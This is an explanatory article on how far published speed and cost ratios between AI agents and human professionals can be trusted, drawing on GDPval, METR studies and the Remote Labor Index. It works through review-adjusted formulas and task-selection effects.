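# How far to trust cost and speed comparisons between AI agents and human professionals

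## What does it mean to say that an AI agent is faster or cheaper than a professional?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. Companies have begun to give agents work that programmers, analysts and designers used to do, and comparisons of their speed and cost have become more common. Usually, someone gives an agent and a professional the same task, records how long each takes and what each costs, and divides one number by the other. The result, such as "60 times faster" or "90 per cent cheaper", is hard to interpret because it leaves out much of what happens around the task.

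Employers use cost and speed comparisons to plan staffing, buyers use them to choose between products, and public bodies and forecasters of automation use them to judge which jobs will change first. Kobie (2026) reported in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business software company ServiceNow, credits AI agents with sparing it 6,000 hires in 2026, and that the company hopes to save $1bn. McDermott said that nobody lost a job to AI and that headcount stayed flat while revenue kept growing. The comparison is therefore with people ServiceNow never employed. Kobie noted that McDermott did not explain the 6,000 figure, and that the company had added fewer than 3,000 staff between 2024 and 2025. If ServiceNow had planned to hire 3,000 people, the same work by the agents would have counted as half as many avoided hires.

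### The basic terms and a first calculation

The deliverable is the finished piece of work a task requires, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. The human baseline is the measured performance, time and cost of the people the agent is compared with, though some of these figures may be estimates. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that the AI company OpenAI built to test models, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals how long each task takes, had other members of the occupation check the answers, and multiplied the hours by the occupation's median wage. The average across the 220 tasks they analysed was 404 minutes and $361.

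The price given for an AI agent is usually the inference cost, meaning the cost of running the model on the task. Providers mostly bill this by the amount of text the model processes.

Patwardhan and colleagues call the simplest comparison the "naive ratio". It is the human's time divided by the model's running time, or the human's cost divided by the model's price, with nothing else counted. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it announced that models can do GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the speed figure is based on the model's running time.

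In a hypothetical example, a professional who costs $60 an hour needs six hours for a task, so the deliverable costs $360. An agent produces a deliverable for the same task in six minutes, for $3 in inference costs.

| Invented example | Professional | Agent | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 360 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 |
| Cost | $360 | $3 | 120 |

This example so far leaves out, among other things, the work of writing instructions for the agent, reading its output and fixing its mistakes. Including these will change both ratios. Once a speed ratio is large, further increases represent very little extra time saved. A second agent that needed only 3 minutes would score 120 for speed, twice as much as the first, but would save just 3 more minutes out of 360.

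### Three kinds of time

"Faster" can refer to the model's running time, the working time of the people involved, or the time until somebody can use the result.

Running time is the easiest to get, since software records it automatically, and it is what goes into the naive ratio. Many readers confuse it with the "time horizons" published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They take Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, for example, to be the length of time the model can work unattended. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explained that a horizon describes how much human labour the model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. When the model succeeds, it usually takes far less time than that.

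Working time is the time people spend on the task, with or without an agent. When they use an agent, METR counts prompting, waiting for output, checking it and writing some of the code by hand, according to its note. Waiting is hard to measure. In a study of software developers, some participants told METR (2026) that they could hardly say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Recording the whole wait makes the agent look slow, while recording none of it leaves out any attention they gave the task during that time.

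One workaround is to estimate a person's attention from transcripts. For an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who were using the coding agent Claude Code, and counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents. An AI model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI. This estimate was about 1.5 to 13 times the working time with AI, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. Running agents in parallel can raise the ratio without making any single task finish sooner. METR treats the numbers as a soft upper limit on the actual productivity gain, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

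The time until use runs from the request to the moment when someone can act on the result. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) reports something close to this for its system, which processes data from neutron crystallography, a way of working out a crystal's structure by scattering neutrons off it. The reported time runs from the user's first query to the final structure file, including the user's own actions and all waiting for the model and its tools. A manual reference run took 435 minutes. With the agent, the average over five runs was about 86 minutes with one underlying model and 94 with another, or roughly five times as fast. This speedup is much smaller than a ratio of 60, but it accounts for the user's time. A laboratory that requires a second scientist to approve the file would still have to add the time for that step.

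An agent can be faster than a professional by one of these measures and slower by another. An agent that works overnight for eight hours after ten minutes of instructions has a longer running time than a professional who needs six hours, but it takes up far less of anyone's working day. If an agent drafts a contract in six minutes and the draft then waits two days for a partner's signature, as a human's draft would, the client notices almost no difference. Which time matters depends on whether the main constraint is staff hours or a deadline.

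### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest design compares an agent working alone with a person working alone. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The people charged $24.79 per task on average, while two versions of an open-source agent cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. The agents date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones. The cost averages include tasks where an agent's work failed, so they measure the price per attempt rather than the price per usable deliverable, and this problem would remain with newer models.

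A second design compares people working with the agent to people working without it. Wang and colleagues could also make this comparison, because some of their freelancers chose to use AI. Those who gave it a single step of the task worked 24.3 per cent faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the entire task were 17.7 per cent slower, largely because they spent time checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because, on the study's own percentages, it rests on about three people, and the researchers suspected that the workers who handed over whole tasks were less skilled. METR's developer studies are stronger in this respect because they randomised whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI in early 2025. In a later round, developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI,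 but the margin of error included no effect, and METR considered the data unreliable because developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing a model alone and testing it together with people measure different things. They would keep the cheap solo tests for screening and reserve trials with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They argue this partly because they want developers to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, but one can accept the distinction without sharing that aim.

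The third comparison is between whole processes, because an employer is often paying for more than the work one person does with an agent. It compares the way the organisation does the work now with the assisted workflow, which runs from specifying the task for the agent to using the checked result. A thought experiment by Lijo shows why the end point matters. Two analysts use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and sends it off after six. The second analyst is twenty-eight minutes faster, but the client now has the two wrong figures, and the six minutes don't include the time that whoever finds them will spend on them.

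A deployment decision needs this third comparison because the employer is replacing one process with another, and the new process includes review and late corrections. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the work that people accept with the total effort behind it, which includes specification, supervision, correction and integration as well as computing. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for qualifying agents for business use, similarly argues that being right in 80 per cent of cases does not by itself make an agent ready or unready. Readiness depends on how reliable the people and the agent are together, how much oversight they need to reach that reliability, and what that costs.

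An organisation may also have more than two processes to choose from. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses data on clinicians who read the same chest X-rays with and without AI support. In all four comparisons, the assisted clinicians scored slightly better than the unassisted ones and slightly worse than the AI model alone. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, the agent alone passed 0.67 per cent of tasks, people alone 18.89 per cent, and people with the agent 31.11 per cent. A hospital and a software firm that tested only whether AI helps their staff would both have found that it does, but the hospital would not have learned that the AI model alone scored higher. These results concern quality, but a test of time or cost can miss an option in the same way.

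### Four choices behind every figure

Anyone who compares AI agents with professionals has to decide which tasks to include, how good the work must be to count as done, which people represent the professionals, and which costs to count. Published speed and cost ratios rarely come with a description of these decisions.

A speed or cost ratio applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. GDPval covers work that a person can do at a computer from a complete written request, and leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but a firm whose staff spend much of their time finding out what clients want cannot assume that GDPval's ratios apply to its work. Differences between kinds of task can be very large. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer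 by sight than for software tasks.

The standard of quality determines which deliverables enter the calculation. Wang and colleagues used programs that check a deliverable at several points. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rank unlabelled deliverables, which yields a win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's deliverable to the human's (studies differ on whether they add ties to this share). A particular employer's standard differs from both. A deliverable that graders rank below an expert's may still be good enough to use, and one they prefer for its presentation may contain an error that rules it out. According to METR's note, an agent would need to succeed at least 98 per cent of the time to be worth using on tasks where the output is hard to verify and reliability is critical.

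*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people and AI be given the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the paper's question of how close AI comes to general human ability. An employer would want a comparison with the people who would otherwise do the job, and they may be much quicker than the average adult, or than the average professional. The comparison also depends on how the human times are averaged. METR combines several people's times on a task with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts, and estimates that the ordinary average would make the human times about 25 per cent longer.

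Inference is not always the small cost it is in the invented example, though people often assume that agents are cheaper. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing for his team costs far more than its employees do. His team works on deep learning and is hardly typical, but the remark shows that agents can cost more than people. Lijo would report inference cost in money, in a separate column from minutes of work, because the value of a minute varies from one workplace to the next.

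The larger omission is usually the human labour that AI work still requires. In the column *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson (2026) and co-author Damian Saccocio urge business leaders to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction. They cite research in which experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found the best models' work usable as it stood about two-thirds of the time. A firm does not know in advance which work will fall in the other third, so it has to pay someone to check.

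## What is left of "100 times faster and cheaper" once review is counted?

The claim that AI is "100 times faster and cheaper" comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the post that introduced GDPval. OpenAI warned that these figures "do not capture the human oversight, iteration, and integration steps" of a real workplace, in a passage reprinted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark*. The GDPval paper estimates the gains that remain when an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the bad ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in that test, the speed gain falls from 90-fold to between 1.12-fold and 1.39-fold.

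### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within them it chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable an expert produced for it. Other experts reviewed each task an average of five times before it went into the set.

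The speed and cost estimates are based on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five for each occupation. In this subset, a model's result for a single occupation, such as lawyers or accountants, therefore comes from five tasks.

The experts who ranked the deliverables came from the relevant occupation and had to explain their choices. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The labels were hidden, but graders could still see each deliverable's style, and Grok's name sometimes appeared in its deliverables.

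Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71 per cent of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Choosing between the two deliverables by coin toss would have produced 50 per cent agreement. Much of this noise averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but not when an employer has one person check one deliverable. Another equally qualified person might well have reached a different verdict.

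### From the naive ratio to the expected time

Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise the expert does the whole task by hand. Four quantities determine how long this takes:

- H is the time the expert needs to do the task without AI, 404 minutes on average.
- M is the model's running time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 (404 divided by the naive ratio of 90).
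- R is the time the expert needs to review a deliverable, 109 minutes on average.
- w is the win rate, 39 per cent for GPT-5, which serves as the probability that the deliverable is good enough.

The expert always spends M + R, and with probability 1 − w has to spend H as well. The expected time with one try is therefore

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed gain of 1.12, which saves the expert 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Redoing failed work takes 246 of the 360 minutes and review takes 109. The model's own speed hardly matters, since an instant answer would have raised the gain only to 1.14.

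The expert could also ask the model again after a bad deliverable. A second try is necessary with probability 1 − w, a third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. If the expert allows n tries before taking over, the expected time is

Tₙ = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿH

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first approaches (M + R)/w, which is the time for one try multiplied by the average number of tries. That average, 1/w, is about 2.6 for GPT-5, which gives 291 minutes and a gain of 1.39.

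The cost calculation has the same form, with $361 for the expert's work, $86 for the review and about 76 cents for GPT-5's inference. The 474-fold naive gain becomes 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with repeated tries. Patwardhan and colleagues made these estimates for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Speed: naive | Speed: one try | Speed: repeated tries | Cost: naive | Cost: one try | Cost: repeated tries |
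|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A figure below 1 means that the model makes the work slower or more expensive. With GPT-4o, the expert would need 464 minutes instead of 404, and more than 14 hours if they kept asking until they got a good deliverable. Yet GPT-4o has the best naive ratios of the four models. Among these four, the better a model's naive ratio is, the less the model helps, in both speed and cost.

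A model saves time only if the human time it replaces, wH, exceeds the time spent getting and reviewing its deliverable, M + R. Here w is the model's win rate and H is the time a human takes to do the task. On these tasks the win rate has to be above about 28 per cent, and o4-mini's is only just above that.

The 39 per cent probably includes ties, although the paper defines w as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 38.8 per cent for wins and ties together and 35.5 per cent for clear wins. With clear wins only, the gains would be 1.08 and 1.26. Including ties seems better for this purpose, since an expert has no reason to redo a deliverable that is as good as their own.

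### How much of a losing deliverable can be saved?

The formula's harshest assumption about the AI is that the expert throws away every deliverable that loses to the human one. A deliverable can lose on layout and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 3 per cent were catastrophic. In another 23 per cent of cases, the new rater thought the model's deliverable was better after all. The raters considered the rest, nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

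If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic deliverables, that would be about 18 per cent of the total instead of 61 per cent, and the gain with one try would be about 2.2. But the employer would have to accept some work that is worse than what its staff produce. That may be fine for an internal summary, but it probably isn't for a client's tax return.

Lijo deals with this uncertainty by calculating both extremes. If the expert has to redo every losing deliverable from scratch, the gain with one try is 1.12. If fixing it takes no time, the last term of the formula disappears, and the gain is 404 / (4.5 + 109), or 3.56. The actual gain in this workflow should lie between the two, and the paper's own estimate with one try is at the bottom of the range.

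The upper bound does not depend on w, so it would be the same for a model that never made a mistake. As long as an expert reviews every deliverable, the review takes 109 minutes, or 27 per cent of the time the task takes by hand. Even a model that finished instantly could therefore make the work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster. Lijo compares this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computer design that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. For a 100-fold gain, the model's run and the expert's review would together have to take no more than about four minutes. To exceed the upper bound, an employer has to make review faster or let some deliverables through unread, and whether either is wise depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

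Lijo's bounds hold only for the workflow in the paper. They would change if the expert needed time to write the request or if some deliverables that beat the human's were still unusable.

### Other assumptions, in both directions

The formula includes time for reviewing the AI's work but not the professional's, although many firms have a supervisor check both. Suppose a human deliverable also needs 109 minutes of review. The task then takes 513 minutes without AI and about 426 with it, if someone also reviews whatever the expert redoes. The gain with one try rises from 1.12 to 1.20, and the ceiling from 3.56 to 4.5. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this omission and add that the human deliverable may be unsatisfactory too.

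GPT-5 also did better when the researchers gave it a general prompt to check its files for errors and formatting problems. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which would save about 20 minutes per task, more than four times the model's whole running time.

Other assumptions make the AI look better than it should. One is that the expert recognises every bad deliverable, which is doubtful when graders disagreed as often as they did here. Another is that a catastrophic error needs only one redo, like any other failure. Based on the severity ratings, about one in 55 of GPT-5's deliverables both lost to the human's and was catastrophic. An expert who saves 44 minutes per task saves about 40 hours over 55 tasks. If the one catastrophic deliverable gets past review and takes more than 40 hours to fix, the expert saves no time overall. Nobody rated the severity of errors in the deliverables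 that won, so this count excludes any serious errors in them.

The published ratios also rely on multiplying averages, which understates the time spent redoing failed work. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so models fail more often on the tasks that take longest to redo. In an invented example, a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on a 100-minute task and 20 per cent of the time on a 700-minute task. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length gives 240 minutes of redoing per task, but the correct figure is 300. The same pattern could help an employer who gives the model only the shorter tasks, provided these are also quicker to review.

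The estimate for repeated tries is more fragile, because it assumes that every attempt has the same 39 per cent chance of success. If the model had a 70 per cent chance on half of the tasks and an 8 per cent chance on the other half, the average would still be 39 per cent, but the expected number of tries would rise from 2.6 to about 7, and the expert would be better off without the model. In practice, most people would give up after two or three tries, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The gain of 1.39 could therefore be too high or too low.

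The requests in GDPval are also more complete than many that people receive at work. Graders considered 89 per cent of the published tasks well specified. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The researchers tested only GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well professionals would have coped with the shorter prompts. However, a professional can usually ask a colleague, and GDPval does not let the model ask anyone.

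An employer can respond by writing longer requests, but the formula leaves out the time spent writing them. GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes with one try, so spending 44 extra minutes on the request would cancel the gain.

### How good are the inputs?

The 404-minute average comes from times that the experts reported themselves and nobody measured. Patwardhan and colleagues say these reports could be off in either direction. Their summary of the data also gives a different average for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours (569 minutes). With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, GPT-5's gain with one try would be 1.24 and the ceiling 5.0. The median in that summary is only 5 hours, so a few very long tasks raise the average considerably.

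The 109 minutes have a firmer basis, since they come from software that monitored the graders, but they measure grading rather than review. A grader reads at least two deliverables and writes a justification, which should take longer than checking one. But a grader can also spot omissions more easily by comparing the model's work with the expert's, and doesn't have to answer for missing something, both of which could make grading faster. The gain depends heavily on this number. If a real review took half as long, the gain with one try would be 1.32 and the ceiling 6.8. If it took 50% longer, GPT-5 would slow the expert down slightly, with a gain of 0.97.

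The researchers note that the median wages they used probably understate what such experienced people cost. But doubling everyone's wages would barely change the gain of 1.18, because the task and its review would both become more expensive. The naive cost ratio would double, from 474 to 948, although the model would be no more useful than before. The gain shrinks if the reviewer earns more than the person who would have done the task. If the review cost twice as much and everything else stayed the same, the gain would fall to 0.92, and using GPT-5 would cost more than not using it.

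### What later models change

GPT-5 is now an old model, and scores on GDPval have risen a great deal since. Patwardhan and colleagues put the best model at roughly 74 per cent, ties included, on their 2026 conference poster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures also include ties, and the announcement does not list clear wins separately.

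At a win rate of 80 per cent, with the other inputs unchanged, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.2 × 404, or about 194 minutes, and the gain with one try is about 2.1. The table below shows the same calculation for several models, using OpenAI's win rates and GPT-5's running and review times throughout.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Gain, ties included | Gain, clear wins only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
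| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | not given | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | not given | 2.3 | – |

Ties made little difference to GPT-5's score, but they account for 21 percentage points of GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly beat the professional on just under half of the tasks.

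The 84.9 per cent appears to be the latest published score against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA, but these rank models against one another, so they cannot supply a value for w. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval score. The newest models may well have a higher win rate than GPT-5.5, but even a perfect win rate would give only 3.56 with these inputs.

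The running time may also have risen above 4.5 minutes. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as more than 11 times as fast as professionals on GDPval tasks, which means a running time of up to 37 minutes. If the expert waits while it runs, the model's gain with one try could be as low as 1.53 instead of 1.75, and the ceiling as low as 2.8. If the expert does something else, the running time takes up almost none of their working day. In either case, GPT-5.2 saves more of the expert's time than GPT-5 did, even though its naive speed ratio is perhaps an eighth as large.

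As the win rate rises, review takes up a larger share of the expected time. It made up 30 per cent with GPT-5, and makes up more than 60 per cent at GPT-5.5's win rate. The 109-minute review time is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and it comes from people grading the models of 2025. Experts may review better work faster, or they may need longer to find errors that are rarer and harder to see. If reviewing GPT-5.5's work takes half as long as the formula assumes, the gain with one try is 3.4. If it takes 50 per cent longer, the gain is 1.8.

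## How does the choice of tasks change the result?

Graders thought that GPT-5 at least matched the professional on about 39 per cent of GDPval tasks. It reached a similar standard on only 1.7 per cent of the real freelance projects that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave it in *Remote Labor Index*. They describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while their own projects include architecture, game development and video animation.

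### What the filters remove from a job

Researchers need tasks that an agent and a professional can both attempt under the same conditions, so they usually apply several filters. All the examples below except the vague request come from the Remote Labor Index.

| Filter | What it removes | Example | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Physical and in-person work | Local photography | AI |
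| Self-contained | Finding context, dealing with clients and colleagues | Tutoring, project management | AI |
| Fully specified | Deciding what needs doing | A client who only knows that sales are down | AI |
| Easy to grade | Work that takes months or special software to judge | Search engine optimisation, back-end programming | Either |
| Already completed by a person | Projects that people failed or abandoned | A design the client rejected | Human |

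Comparisons limited to digital tasks leave out a large part of the economy. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), physical tasks that robots can already perform, mostly in limited settings, make up 34 per cent of US working hours. Physical work as a whole makes up more than that, because robots cannot yet do all of it. These comparisons leave out less of the work in office jobs, but Mollick points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

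A self-contained, fully specified task also spares the agent much of the work that normally comes first. In a real job, someone has to notice that the client's budget has changed, ask a colleague which version of the data is right, and decide whether the report is worth writing. The briefs in the Remote Labor Index come from the freelancers who had finished the projects and knew what information mattered, and the researchers went back to them when something was unclear or missing. An agent therefore starts with answers that the freelancer may have had to get from the client. If the freelancer's reported hours include those conversations, the comparison includes time the human spent on work that the agent never had to do.

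Choosing only completed projects favours the professionals, because it gives them a success rate of 100 per cent. Freelancers sometimes misread briefs or drop out, but the benchmark excludes those projects. The freelancers also chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and presumably left out their worst.

These filters are one reason why an agent's success on tasks does not show that it can do a whole job. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 24 of them on tasks that would pass the filters. If an agent did those tasks 100 times faster and nobody had to review the results, the week's work would still take a little over 16 hours, making the analyst about 2.5 times as fast.

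Tasks in a job also depend on one another. A benchmark supplies correct input files for every task, whereas an employee often starts from the result of the previous step. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get ten successive steps right only 35 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The figure is higher if errors tend to occur in the same runs.

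In February 2026, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work. They expected higher scores to go with greater practical usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

### The Remote Labor Index

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the AI data and testing company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. They started with the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and dropped 21 that did not suit a standard test. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and added some work they found online. After several rounds of review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200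 and the mean was $633.

Scale AI chose freelance projects because each one is self-contained, with a clear brief, price and deliverable. This makes them easy to test agents on, but they differ from much salaried work because the client has already decided what to buy and separated it from the rest of the business.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. The AI deliverable passes if a majority think it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

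The standard is strict in that the evaluators' scale has no grade for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable. Nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval were of this kind. The researchers also audited every deliverable that evaluators had passed, which can only lower an agent's score because it corrects wrong passes but not wrong rejections.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but high agreement is likely even by chance when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3 per cent of deliverables would agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

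In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the $143,991 total. Many of the failures were obvious. Across all agents, about 18 per cent of deliverables contained corrupt or unusable files and 36 per cent were incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

### 15.8 or 16.1 per cent?

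By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to about 16 per cent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 per cent in early July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now both give 15.8 per cent.

The higher figure, 16.1 per cent, came from an unfinished test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had completed 35 of those 218 successfully, so its rate would have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed all 22 missing projects. A large change was not expected, according to the Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), because the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and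 levels of difficulty.

The later figure, 15.8 per cent, is the one to use. It fits 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 succeeded on three of the remaining 22 projects, though neither organisation gives the count. The difference between the earlier and later figures is tiny compared with the uncertainty of a test with 240 projects. If those projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 21 per cent.

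The rise since 2025 is due to a more generous test set-up as well as better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5. It also gave the agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved it or the budget ran out. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from better models without rerunning the 2025 agents in this set-up.

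Fable 5 got the larger budget because it costs more per unit of text and would otherwise have run out of budget on many projects. The larger budget seems reasonable in a test of ability, but it matters for cost. The model with the highest automation rate is not necessarily the cheapest per accepted project. If every attempt had used its full budget, one accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Actual spending may have been much lower, since the budgets were upper limits.

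Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of cost savings, which they call autoflation. For each project they take the human's price or the price of a successful AI deliverable, whichever is lower:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower prices) / (sum of the human prices)

This formula gives a failed AI deliverable an infinite price, so it counts the human's price instead and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. In an invented example, people charge $600 for each of 100 projects, while an agent costs $150 per attempt and succeeds on 16. Autoflation is then 12 per cent. But a client who tried the agent on every project would pay $15,000 for the attempts and $50,400 for people to do the other 84. The total, $65,400, is 9 per cent more than hiring people for all 100. The client would save 12 per cent only by knowing in advance which projects the agent can do.

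In the 2026 results, the length of a project doesn't help predict whether agents will succeed, because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human completion time increased. On coding tasks and on GDPval, however, models do worse on longer work. The Center for AI Safety cites music transcription as work that is quick for a skilled professional but still beyond the agents. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

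The choice of projects may also make agents look worse than they would in many offices. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design and media work, while the 2025 agents succeeded mainly at relatively simple audio and image projects, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. The researchers left out back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, although programming is among the things agents do best. Mazeika and colleagues defend the mix by arguing that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software and writing far more than the freelance market does. That is a good reason for a study of freelancing, but a software company would need a different sample.

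Neither the leaderboard nor the Center for AI Safety's update includes results for models newer than Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best current rate is probably higher than 15.8 per cent.

### Why AI graders overrated the newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers are tempted to use an AI grader or keep only tasks that software can mark. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that opened the AI's and the human professional's deliverables in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the grader's threshold so that it passed about 3 per cent of the deliverables from four earlier models, close to the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. It then used the grader with the same threshold on two newer models.

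| Model | Human evaluators | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI grader would have rated GPT-5.5 higher than human evaluators rated Fable 5. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help developers track progress, but the automation rates it produces are far too high.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the grader's weakness at operating professional software, which the agents it grades share. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the model and inspect the geometry to discover this.

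This may also explain why the threshold worked for earlier models. A grader needs little skill to reject a corrupt file or a very short video. Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes, and more of their remaining faults are ones that only a competent user of the software would find, so the same threshold can fail on their work.

### What 65 per cent of a rubric is worth

In its October test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work instead of a freelance market (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

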